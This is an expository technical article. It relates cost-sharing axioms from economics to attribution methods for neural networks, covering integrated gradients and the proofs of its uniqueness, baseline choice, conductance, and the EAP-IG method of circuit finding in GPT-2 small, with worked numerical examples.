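Together with additivity and dummy, scale invariance and average-cost pricing leave only Aumann-Shapley, while demand monotonicity and the upper bound leave only the serial rule. Scale invariance and demand monotonicity leave a whole family, the random-order rules, which serve the shops one at a time but may give some orders more weight than others. Shapley-Shubik is the member that satisfies anonymity, the requirement that the charges not depend on how we label the shops. (Sun and Sundararajan's statement of this result also requires the charges to vary continuously when a demand is near zero.)

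Aumann-Shapley violates demand monotonicity for the cost function q₁q₂/(q₁ + q₂). With orders of 1 and 1, the total cost is 1/2 and each shop pays 1/4. If shop 1 raises its order to 3, the total cost rises to 3/4, but shop 1's charge falls to 3/16 and shop 2's rises to 9/16. This happens because the marginal cost of shop 1's product is the square of shop 2's share of the total quantity. That share is 1/2 all along the straight line to orders of 1 and 1, so shop 1 pays 1/4 per unit. The share is 1/4 all along the line to orders of 3 and 1, so shop 1 pays only 1/16 per unit. Shop 1's charge would instead rise to 3/8 under Shapley-Shubik and to 1/2 under the serial rule.

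The serial rule fails scale invariance because it relies on delivering to the shops at the same rate, which has no meaning without common units. If the cost is q₁q₂ and the orders are 1 and 2, the serial charges are 1/2 and 3/2. If shop 2 instead counts its order as one pair, the cost function becomes 2q₁q₂ and the orders are 1 and 1. The charges then become 1 and 1, although the workshop makes the same goods.

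Friedman and Moulin also proved that no other combination of the four axioms is compatible with additivity and dummy. A short argument rules out each of the three other pairs.

Average-cost pricing violates the upper bound in the example above. When the cost is (q₁ + q₂)³ and the orders are 1 and 2, shop 1 pays 9 under average-cost pricing, but its upper bound is 8.

Very unequal orders show the conflict between scale invariance and the upper bound. Suppose shop 1 orders 1 unit and shop 2 orders 100 units of the same good, and a cost arises only when total output passes 2. Supplying each shop with 1 unit would not incur this cost, so under the upper bound shop 1 pays none of it. The workshop must therefore complete shop 1's order before output passes 2, when shop 2 has received at most 1% of its order. If we swap the orders, the workshop must complete shop 2's order before shop 1 has received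 more than 1% of its own. But scale invariance requires the same schedule in both cases, measured in fractions of each order, and no schedule can meet both conditions.

Demand monotonicity conflicts with average-cost pricing. Suppose the workshop needs a machine costing 1 as soon as both shops have received at least one unit. Average-cost pricing requires deliveries to be proportional to the orders, on average over the schedules. If shop 1's order is enormous, shop 1 will almost certainly receive its first unit before shop 2 does. Shop 2's first unit then makes the machine necessary, so shop 2 pays for nearly all of it. Shop 1's charge therefore approaches zero as its order grows, and demand monotonicity then requires the charge to be zero for every order. By the same argument, shop 2's charge is also zero, so nobody pays for the machine.

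Any three of the four axioms include at least one of these impossible pairs, so a rule with additivity and dummy can satisfy at most two of the four. Defending Aumann-Shapley by its axioms therefore means giving up demand monotonicity and the upper bound, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that is the right choice. Sprumont (2010), in *An Axiomatization of the Serial Cost-Sharing Method*, later defended the serial rule with a stronger form of demand monotonicity, which requires that when a group of users raise their demands, they do not all pay less.

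### From costs to models

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) match the cost function to a machine-learning model, the users to its input features, and the charges to attributions. The same correspondence applies to patches inside a network.

| Cost sharing | Attribution to inputs | Attribution to components |
|---|---|---|
| Cost function C | Model's output | Metric F(t) |
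| Demand qᵢ | Value of input i | Full patch, tᵢ = 1 |
| Zero demand | Baseline value | No patch, tᵢ = 0 |
| Charge | Attribution | Component's score |
| Efficiency | Completeness | Scores sum to the joint effect |

The Aumann-Shapley rule corresponds to integrated gradients, and the Shapley-Shubik rule corresponds to baseline Shapley. Additivity becomes linearity, which also covers weighted sums. For the product function, the costs calculated above become attributions of 2/3 and 1/3 under integrated gradients, and 1/2 each under baseline Shapley.

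The serial rule has had little influence on attribution. In F(t), every component moves from 0 to 1, so increasing the components at equal rates, as the serial rule does, follows the same straight line as increasing them proportionally, as Aumann-Shapley does. The two rules therefore give the same scores. They would differ if the serial rule used raw activations, but a unit of one neuron's activation may not be comparable with a unit of another's.

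Immunity to splitting also applies to attribution. Whether a researcher treats two attention heads as two components or as one, both heads change together along the straight line, so the Aumann-Shapley score of the pair is the sum of the separate scores. Baseline Shapley doesn't guarantee this, because merging the heads removes the orders in which another component comes between them.

Several assumptions from economics don't hold for models. A demand of zero is a natural starting point for a bill, but an input such as temperature has no natural zero. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore use affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same whether the model takes temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The researcher also has to choose a baseline and measure the change from it. Calculating charges from zero at both the baseline and the new input, then subtracting, can credit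 a variable that didn't change. Suppose the function is x₁x₂ and only x₁ changes, taking the input from (1, 1) to (3, 1). The Aumann-Shapley charges from zero are 1/2 each at the start and 3/2 each at the end, so subtraction attributes 1 to each variable. Following the line from (1, 1) to (3, 1) instead attributes 2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

A model's output can also fall when an input rises, whereas the standard theory assumes that costs never fall as demand grows. That assumption makes it reasonable to forbid negative charges, but attributions must be allowed to be negative because a component may lower the metric. Economists also allow negative charges in some settings. Bahel and Trudeau describe a country that uses no gas but lets a pipeline cross its territory. This lowers the cost for others, so the users may owe the country a payment.

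The larger change is that inputs and components have no claim to fair treatment. A shop can object to its bill or order unwanted goods to lower it, but a neuron can't object to its score or manipulate it. Some axioms have other justifications. Dummy prevents a method from giving credit to an input that doesn't affect the model's output, and linearity makes the scores for a logit difference equal the difference between the scores for the two logits. The upper bound loses most of its appeal because it is meant to protect small users from large ones.

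Demand monotonicity still matters to anyone who reads the scores. If a model computes x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂), raising x₁ from 1 to 3 with x₂ fixed at 1 raises the output from 1/2 to 3/4 but lowers the integrated gradients attribution to x₁ from 1/4 to 3/16. A smaller attribution therefore doesn't show that the input contributed less evidence.

The theorems also concern rules that must work for every cost function, while a researcher usually has one particular model. Sun and Sundararajan point out that several rules may satisfy all the axioms on a narrower class of functions. For example, Aumann-Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity for any convex cost function, such as (q₁ + q₂)³. The axioms that normally single out Shapley-Shubik then no longer exclude Aumann-Shapley, although the two rules give different charges. Sun and Sundararajan suspected that the uniqueness theorems would extend from costs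 to attributions after some modification, but did not prove it.

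## Integrated gradients and the proofs that it is unique

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) brought the Aumann-Shapley rule into machine learning as integrated gradients, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The paper offered a proof that integrated gradients is, in a certain sense, the only method with the right properties. Both steps of the proof had gaps, and the theorems that replaced it require stronger axioms.

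### Definition and completeness

Let x be the input and x′ the baseline. The score of input i is:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x)

To prove completeness, let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output after the inputs have moved a fraction α of the way from x′ to x.

1. By the chain rule, g′(α) is the sum over i of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ, with the slopes taken at that point on the line.
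2. Averaging both sides over α from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′) on the left and the sum of the scores on the right.

For the product function, t₁²t₂, the scores are the Aumann-Shapley charges calculated earlier, 2/3 and 1/3. For the backup function, t₁ + t₂ − t₁t₂, both slopes at the point (α, α) are 1 − α, which averages 1/2 as α goes from 0 to 1, so both scores are 1/2.

| | Product: components 1 and 2 | Backup: components 1 and 2 |
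|---|---|---|
| Isolated effects | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Last-in effects | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The scores add up to the joint effect of 1 in both cases, but none of them is the result of patching a component. Swapping the input and the baseline only reverses the signs of the scores, because the line between them contains the same points in either direction. Isolated effects, however, can change completely when the direction of patching is reversed.

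Software approximates the average with a sum over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total attribution within 5% of F(x) − F(x′), although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking the total and adding points if it is off. This check can't detect errors that cancel between inputs.

### An answer to saturation

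Their example of saturation has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged, so the function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The slope at the input is 0, so multiplying the gradient by the change in x gives a score of 0, although the output has risen by 1. Using the slope at the baseline, which is 1, gives a score of 2. Between the baseline and the input, the slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2 and integrated gradients gives 2 × 1/2 = 1.

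With five equally spaced points, the last of them at the input, the sum comes to 0.8. With fifty points it comes to 0.96.

This is a good reason to prefer integrated gradients to a single gradient, but not to other complete methods. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that if a function depends on only one input, completeness and dummy are enough to make that input's score equal the whole change. Baseline Shapley also gives 1 here, and the methods differ only when inputs interact.

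### The claim of 2017

A path method can use any path from the baseline to the input, like a delivery schedule in cost sharing. At each small step, it credits each input variable with the function's slope in that variable times the variable's change. Every path method satisfies completeness, by the same proof as before, as well as linearity, dummy and implementation invariance.

The scores for the function x₁x₂ depend on the route. Along any route from (0, 0) to (1, 1) on which neither input decreases, the score of x₁ is the area under the curve and the score of x₂ is the area above it within the unit square. The straight line gives each input a score of 1/2, while the curve x₂ = x₁² gives 1/3 for x₁ and 2/3 for x₂.

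Sundararajan and colleagues first cited Friedman's cost-sharing theorem for the claim that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. They then argued that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Two inputs are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output. If they also have the same baseline value and the same final value, a symmetry-preserving method must give them the same score.

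The proof of the second step starts from a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones. If the path between them is not straight, one input is larger than another along some part of it. We can then build a function that is symmetric in these two inputs but changes only along that part of the path, and the two inputs receive different scores. For example, on the curve x₂ = x₁², x₁ is larger than x₂ between the endpoints and gets the smaller score for the function x₁x₂.

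Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged as an exception that methods averaging over several paths can satisfy all the same axioms, as baseline Shapley does. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients credits x₁ with the whole change of 1, because x₁ is always the smaller along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Baseline Shapley gives each input 1/2, because neither can raise the minimum alone. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

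They argued against baseline Shapley on practical grounds. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so switching them one at a time from baseline to actual value, in just one order, takes 10,000 runs of the network. Baseline Shapley also runs the network on mixtures of input and baseline that may be unlike anything in the training data.

### Bent paths that preserve symmetry

The symmetry axiom applies only when two inputs have the same baseline value and the same final value. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that a method can therefore satisfy the axiom by using a straight path in those cases and a curved path in all others. They gave a formula for two inputs in which the path curves more as the differences between the inputs' values grow. The path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is straight, but the path from (0, 0) to (1, 2) runs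 through the points (t², t² + t). For the function x₁x₂, this curved path gives x₁ a score of 7/6 and x₂ a score of 5/6, while the straight path gives each a score of 1.

Their formula moves an input backwards at first if the gap is large, for example on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gave a version that is always monotone, so each input moves only toward its final value. They also tried a stronger symmetry axiom, under which exchanging the values of two symmetric inputs must exchange their scores. This axiom doesn't single out the straight line either. A method may use a path from (1, 0) to (2, 1) through the corner (2, 0), as long as its path from (0, 1) to (1, 2) is the mirror image.

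Lerma and Lucas call their example artificial and think giving up straight lines would need some justification. But the serial rule from cost sharing is a natural counterexample. It moves all the inputs at the same rate, so inputs with equal values stay equal, but the path bends when one input reaches its final value before another.

Researchers also use paths that aren't straight for practical reasons. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the model to reduce noise, and argues that symmetric inputs get equal scores if their values stay equal along the path. Because the path depends on the model, the scores for a sum of two models need not equal the sum of their scores, so the method does not satisfy linearity.

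### Functions that can fall

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found the gap in the first step. Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall and charges are never negative. Neither assumption holds for a network and its attributions, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Their counterexample again uses x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). The route makes a detour through (0, 1) and (1, 1):

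1. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 changes nothing, because x₁ is 0.
2. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output to 1, and x₁ gets a credit of 1.
3. Lowering x₂ back to 0 lowers the output to 0, and x₂ gets a credit of −1.

The method that uses this route satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, but it gives x₂ a score of −1 even though x₂ has the same value in the input and the baseline. No average of monotone routes can do this, and Friedman's theorem involves only monotone routes. It was still an open question in 2022 whether every method with these four properties is an average of routes, monotone or not.

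Sundararajan and Najmi's 2020 uniqueness proof has the same gap. They wrote a model as the difference between two non-decreasing functions and treated each function's scores as cost shares, but their axioms allow those scores to be negative.

Some later papers omit the correction. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) still cites Friedman as proof that only path methods satisfy completeness, additivity and dummy. The survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, restates the 2017 uniqueness result without the objections.

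### The repaired theorems

Lundstrom and colleagues closed the gap in the first step with one more axiom, non-decreasing positivity. If no movement from the baseline toward the input can lower the output, this axiom requires that no input feature receive a negative score. In 2023, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn built on this to give several sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients.

| Requirements | Methods that meet them |
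|---|---|
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity | Averages of monotone path methods |
| A single monotone path, symmetry, affine scale invariance | Integrated gradients |
| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Integrated gradients |
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | Integrated gradients |

These results hold for analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. Most of them extend to ReLU networks wherever the scores exist, but the last row then also needs either non-decreasing positivity or a version of symmetric monotonicity that doesn't rely on derivatives.

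The proof of the first row reuses Friedman's theorem. It adds a steep enough linear function to the network that the sum never decreases. Non-decreasing positivity then ensures that the sum's scores are never negative, so the theorem applies. Completeness and dummy fix the linear function's scores, and linearity lets us subtract them to get the network's scores.

Non-decreasing positivity is easy to accept for inputs. A negative score suggests that an input lowered the output, which would be misleading if moving that input toward its current value could never lower the output. The axiom is harder to extend to hidden layers, because a neuron's activation can rise and then fall while the inputs move along a straight line.

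Baseline Shapley is an average of monotone paths, so the first row does not distinguish it from integrated gradients. Each of the other rows does so by adding a condition that a user of neural networks could question.

### Affine scale invariance and a single path

The path of Lerma and Lucas violates affine scale invariance, which requires that the scores not depend on an input's units or zero point. In the example with an input of (1, 2), suppose we count the second input in pairs. The function becomes 2x₁x₂ and the input becomes (1, 1), where the path is straight, so the scores change from 7/6 and 5/6 to 1 and 1.

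The axiom closes the gap in the symmetry proof because rescaling can set every baseline value to zero and every input value to one, provided that each input differs from its baseline. Symmetry then applies to every pair of inputs, so they all have to advance together.

The axiom is reasonable for tables of data in which one column holds ages and another incomes. It is less compelling for images, where all pixels share a scale. A user could reject it for images and follow the serial rule, under which all pixels brighten from a black baseline at the same rate and the dim ones reach their final values first.

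The requirement of a single path is harder to defend. Baseline Shapley satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance, and only the single-path requirement excludes it. That requirement is imposed because one path takes less compute than many, but this doesn't make the scores more accurate.

### Proportionality

Proportionality requires the scores to be proportional to the inputs when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the inputs. It applies average-cost pricing to models. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models, since it suits contributions of the same kind.

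Proportionality looks more relevant to networks when combined with affine scale invariance, which extends it to weighted sums. A neuron computes a function of a weighted sum, so the two axioms together divide its output in proportion to each term. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 2). The output rises from 0 to 1, and integrated gradients attributes 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂, in proportion to the two terms. Baseline Shapley attributes 1/2 to each, because neither term exceeds the threshold of 2 without the other. A user has reason to accept proportionality when asking how much each term supplied, but not when asking which terms were needed to activate the neuron.

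### Symmetric monotonicity

Symmetric monotonicity compares an input i of a function F with an input j of a function G. If the slope of F with respect to i is no greater than the slope of G with respect to j everywhere between the baseline and the input, then i's score per unit of change can't be greater than j's. Equal slopes therefore mean equal scores per unit of change. The axiom also gives a score of zero to any input that equals its baseline value.

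This is enough to fix the scores in the product function t₁²t₂. Its slope in t₂ is t₁². The function t₁³/3 has the same slope in t₁ and depends only on t₁, so completeness and dummy give component 1 a score of 1/3 in that function. Component 2 must then also score 1/3 in the product, which leaves 2/3 for component 1.

*Explaining Risks* (Chen, 2025) argues for monotonicity axioms with a credit-scoring example. A payment more than three months late should raise the predicted probability of default more than a shorter delay, so if a borrower has at least as many long delays as short ones, the long delays should have the larger score. But this example doesn't require the full axiom. Chen reports that baseline Shapley satisfies a weaker version that compares two inputs of the same model, and satisfies symmetric monotonicity only when both slopes belong to the same input.

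The full axiom makes the scores depend on slopes at intermediate values. That is reasonable for a count of late payments or a temperature, but harder to justify for a word, because the network never processes a partly present word in normal use. For example, the functions t₁²t₂ and t₁t₂ agree whenever each component is fully on or fully off, but integrated gradients gives the components 2/3 and 1/3 for the first function and 1/2 each for the second.

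### A split of 100 to 1

For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 2), the output rises from 0 to 2¹⁰¹. Integrated gradients attributes 100/101 of this increase to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂, while baseline Shapley attributes half to each. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive and the unequal one equitable, since the calculation multiplies by x₁ a hundred times and by x₂ once. They also prove that integrated gradients is the only method that divides every such product in proportion to the exponents and whose scores for a function's Taylor approximations converge to its scores for the function itself.

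Whether the split is fair depends on how large a change the user has in mind. Lowering x₁ by 1% cuts the output by 63%, while lowering x₂ by 1% cuts it by 1%, so x₁ is more important for small changes. But setting either input to zero removes the whole output, so an experiment that switches inputs fully on or off shows the same effect for both.

### Ties

The average slope does not exist for some functions. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂, so neither partial derivative exists anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

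Software still returns a number, but the result depends on how the maximum is written. The usual convention sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gives the whole score to x₂, while ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives it to x₁. Implementation invariance therefore fails in practice. Replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation gives 1/2 to each input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that such approximations converge to integrated gradients when kinks make up a negligible part of the line, but this case violates that condition.

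Near a tie, the scores exist but are unstable. Moving the input from (1, 1.01) to (1.01, 1) shifts all the attribution from x₂ to x₁. Lundstrom and colleagues show more generally that a small change in input may change the scores abruptly in networks with ReLU or a maximum, but not in networks whose gradient changes smoothly enough. Ties are plausible in images, because neighbouring patches of plain white stay equal along the whole path from a black baseline.

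Kinks also affect the proof of completeness. The 2017 proof assumed only that the function is continuous and has a derivative almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas note that Cantor's staircase meets this condition and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so averaging the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Their corrected proof assumes that the function's steepness is bounded, which is true of ordinary networks, and that the function has a derivative at almost every point of the path itself.

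### Results from 2024 to 2026

Recent work has separated the choice of path from the division of credit along it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, prove that once the path is fixed, slope times movement is the only way to assign credit under their axioms. The proof relies heavily on one axiom, which requires an input's score to depend only on the rate at which that input changes the output along the path. The theorem does not determine the path. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) likewise calls straight lines attractive but "not mandatory", since different paths divide interactions differently. In the theorems with proportionality and symmetric monotonicity, however, the straight line follows from the axioms, so Sarpong and Commey go too far when they write that every characterisation of integrated gradients fixes the path in advance.

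Taimeskhanov and Garreau object that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that any method satisfying completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom gives each input a score equal to its gradient times its change, plus a term for what the tangent approximation leaves out. If small changes in a function's values can cause only small changes in the scores, the function's curvature limits this second term. They conclude that such methods must behave similarly, and they keep only linearity in their own framework.

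The limit is small only for nearly linear functions. For the product, the gradient at the baseline is zero, so the second part is the whole score. The stability condition also excludes integrated gradients. For example, the function 0.01 × sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 10 and x₂ a score of −10.

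Such scores satisfy completeness because they cancel. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) therefore proposes an axiom against cancellation, along with curved paths meant to reduce it. But some cancellation is genuine, since the completeness, linearity and dummy axioms together require scores of 1 and −1 for the function x₁ − x₂.

Other new methods give up an axiom on purpose. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) follows the causal relations among the inputs and satisfies all but one of the usual axioms. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a family of methods that divide the change in output at each step according to weights computed from the gradient. Weights proportional to the slopes give roughly integrated gradients, while an existing variant uses the squared slopes. For x₁ + 2x₂, moving from (0, 0)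 to (1, 1), this variant gives the inputs scores of 0.6 and 2.4, while integrated gradients gives 1 and 2. The scores still add up to the change in output, 3, but the variant is not linear.

### The choice of baseline

None of the uniqueness theorems selects a baseline, and the attributions depend on which one is used. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 1/2 to each variable. With a baseline of (1, 0), it assigns 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. Both answers are correct, but the second covers only the effect of raising x₂ from 0 to 1 while x₁ stays at 1. Similarly, the contrasting prompt determines what a patching experiment can detect.

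Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output itself rather than its difference from the baseline's output. A near-zero output isn't sufficient, because an image with tiny adversarial changes can also have one, and the scores would then reflect those changes. They therefore also want the baseline to contain no signal, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word. The zero vectors don't represent a valid text, but Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

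With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero because the score contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. This happens even if the network recognises a blackbird by its colour. One remedy is to average the scores from a black and a white baseline. Another is expected gradients, which averages over many baselines, usually training examples. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes this method as a response to the problem. Zhang, Lin and colleagues instead learn a flow that carries random noise to real images with as little movement as possible, and trace each image back to its own starting point. In the ideal case the path is straight, so the result is integrated gradients with a different baseline for each image.

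When scores are averaged over several baselines, they add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines, which is the form of completeness that Lundstrom and colleagues give. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), averaging over the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) gives 1/4 for x₁ and 3/4 for x₂, which differs from the result for either baseline alone.

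## Path averages for components inside a network

The theorems about integrated gradients assume that a researcher can set every input independently, but changing one component inside a network also changes the later components that depend on it. A researcher can still average the components' gradients along a path, but the scores depend on which components the researcher varies, and the scores of all the components in a network usually don't add up to the change in the output.

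### Moving one component or all of them

In the function F(t), where tᵢ is the fraction of component i's patch that is applied, the slope in tᵢ can be averaged along two natural paths. If component i moves from 0 to 1 while the others stay at 0, the average is component i's isolated effect. If all the components move from 0 to 1 together, the average is component i's share of the joint effect, which is its Aumann-Shapley charge.

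In the backup function, for example, component 1's slope stays at 1 as long as component 2 is unpatched, but averages only 1/2 if component 2 moves too. Only the second average therefore includes the interaction.

Researchers call both averages integrated gradients. The path average that Zhang and Wang tested on attention heads moves one head at a time, so activation patching is the right check for it. A share of 2/3 for component 1 of the product function is also correct, even though patching component 1 alone changes nothing. Moving components one at a time requires a separate set of passes for each component, while moving them together requires only one set.

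### Completeness over a cut

Suppose component a copies the input, component b copies a, and the output copies b. All of them are 0 in the clean run and 1 in the contrasting run. Patching a changes the output by 1, and so does patching b. Every slope is 1, so each component's path average is also 1. Both scores count the same change, which passes through a and then b, so they add up to 2 even though the output changes by only 1.

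Completeness holds over a cut, a set of components that every route from the input to the output passes through exactly once. In the chain, a alone is a cut and so is b alone, but the two together are not. The proof has three steps:

1. Every route passes through the cut, so the metric is a function H of the activations there.
2. As the input moves from its clean to its contrasting value, these activations trace a curve from their clean to their contrasting values.
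3. For each small step along the curve, credit each component with the slope of H in its activation times the change in its activation. As with any path method, these credits add up to the whole change in the metric.

To make a cut from the attention heads in one layer, we must also include the copy of the residual stream that skips them as a component, because it carries information past the heads. To make a cut from connections, we can take every edge that crosses a boundary between two layers. If we instead add up the scores of all the edges in a model, we count most changes many times.

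The scores in the chain do add up to F(1) − F(0), which is 2 here because additive shifts count the copied change twice.

### Conductance

The credits in step 3 define conductance, a method that Dhamdhere and colleagues published in 2018. A component's conductance is the average, along the path, of the product of two quantities, the metric's slope with respect to the component's activation and the rate at which that activation changes. According to Lundstrom and colleagues, Shrikumar and colleagues later recognised conductance as an extended path method and found a faster way to compute it.

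For example, a network can compute the product function x₁²x₂ by multiplying the outputs of two neurons, h = x₁x₂ and k = x₁, which form a cut. When the inputs have moved a fraction α of the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1), h is α² and k is α. The slope of the output in h is k, or α, and h changes at a rate of 2α, so the conductance of h is the average of 2α² over the path, which is 2/3. The slope in k is h, or α², and k changes at a rate of 1, so its conductance is 1/3.

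The chain rule also divides these credits by input:

| | Through h | Through k | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| x₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Total | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The row totals are the integrated gradients scores of the inputs, and the column totals are the conductances of the neurons. In the example, h accounts for the whole score of x₂. For images, Lundstrom and colleagues introduced an efficient method for estimating how much each internal neuron contributed to the score of a region that integrated gradients highlights.

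### The EAP-IG algorithm

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, added a path average to edge attribution patching. Their method, EAP-IG, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean and contrasting prompts, and store the output of every component.
2. Blend the embeddings of the two prompts, the vectors that represent their tokens. With five steps, the blends are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean.
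3. Run the model on each blend, and backpropagate to get the gradient of the metric with respect to every component's input.
4. Average the five gradients. The score of the edge from A to B is the dot product of A's contrasting output minus its clean output with the average gradient at B's input.

EAP-IG blends embeddings because there is nothing halfway between two words. It uses the same five forward and backward passes for every edge. Unlike the plain gradient, it also works with KL divergence, because the gradient of KL divergence generally isn't zero at the blends.

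EAP-IG does not preserve completeness for components, even over a cut and with unlimited blends. It multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation, whereas conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation at that step. In the example with h and k, the average gradients are 1/2 and 1/3 and both activations change by 1, so the scores add up to 5/6 instead of 1.

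| | h | k | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated effects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conductance | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Straight line between activations | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG with an exact average | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/6 |

The missing amount is the covariance between the gradient and the rate at which the activation changes. For h, both are largest near the end of the path, so multiplying their averages gives too little. The covariance is zero if either stays constant. Token embeddings move at a constant rate, so their scores are complete, but activations deeper in the network usually follow curves. A researcher could restore completeness by multiplying each gradient by the change in activation over that step of the path, which the forward passes already provide.

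A variant by Marks and colleagues corresponds to the third row of the table. It moves the activations in one layer along a straight line and repeats this for every layer, so its scores divide each layer's joint effect among the components in that layer. Hanna and colleagues found that this variant's circuits were about as good as those of EAP-IG, but it requires more computation for deeper models. Another variant, in the AutoCircuit software, moves the outputs of all components at once, even though some of them feed into others. It did worse than EAP-IG on five of six tasks.

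### Faithful circuits without accurate effects

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges between heads, neuron layers, the embeddings and the output. They built each circuit backwards from the output, repeatedly adding whichever edge into the circuit had the largest absolute score. They then replaced the activations on all other edges with contrasting ones. Faithfulness is the fraction of the gap between the contrasting and clean metrics that the circuit recovers, so 1 means the circuit alone gives the clean result.

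EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those from the plain gradient on every task. The difference was about 0.1 for small circuits on the year-comparison task and at least 0.2 on the task of naming a capital's country. On subject–verb agreement, the plain gradient's circuits had zero faithfulness until they reached 1,000 edges. They lacked the edge from the embeddings to the first neuron layer, and many of their heads had no inputs within the circuit. On sentences with two names, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly exceeded 0.8.

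Better estimates of isolated effects explain only part of EAP-IG's advantage. On every task, its scores correlated above 0.8 with the measured effects, more strongly than the plain gradient's scores did. But its errors were not consistently smaller than the plain gradient's, and it ranked the full set of edges less accurately. Its ranking agreed better with exact patching only for roughly the top 50 edges.

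These experiments also show that recovering the components of a known circuit is a weak test. For sentences with two names, the smallest plain-gradient circuit containing 90% of the known circuit's components had a faithfulness of zero. For year comparisons, the equivalent circuit had a faithfulness of 51%.

### The error of a short sum

The blends in EAP-IG include the clean prompt but not the contrasting one. For the merged product, t³, where both components move together, five blends give the slope 3t² at t = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. These slopes average 0.72, but the true effect is 1. Averaging the slopes at the midpoints of the five intervals (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) gives 0.99.

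| Points used | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints, including the clean run | 0.72 | 0.855 |
| Midpoints | 0.99 | 0.9975 |

With m points, the endpoint sum's error is roughly the difference between the slopes at the two ends of the path, divided by 2m. Doubling the number of points roughly halves this error and, if the slope changes smoothly, cuts the midpoint sum's error to about a quarter. A sharp bend between two points can make either sum inaccurate.

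Circuit finding works despite large errors of this kind. Hanna and colleagues varied the number of steps on three tasks and found that three steps gave circuits about as faithful as fifty did. Averaging the gradients of just the clean and contrasting runs also matched EAP-IG on five of the six tasks, although for t³ this average would be 1.5 instead of 1. They suggest that accurate sums may not matter for finding circuits, or that the two prompts' activations are close enough for a few steps to suffice. Dividing a joint effect requires more accuracy, which midpoints provide without extra passes.

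### A path that follows the model

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argued in *EAP-GP* that the straight line wastes steps in flat regions. For one edge in the task with two names, they found that the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the line. EAP-GP therefore builds a path that depends on the model. Starting at the clean activation, it repeatedly computes the squared distance between the current output and the contrasting output, then moves the activation one unit in the direction that reduces this distance fastest. The score is the average gradient at the points visited, times the total difference between the clean and contrasting activations.

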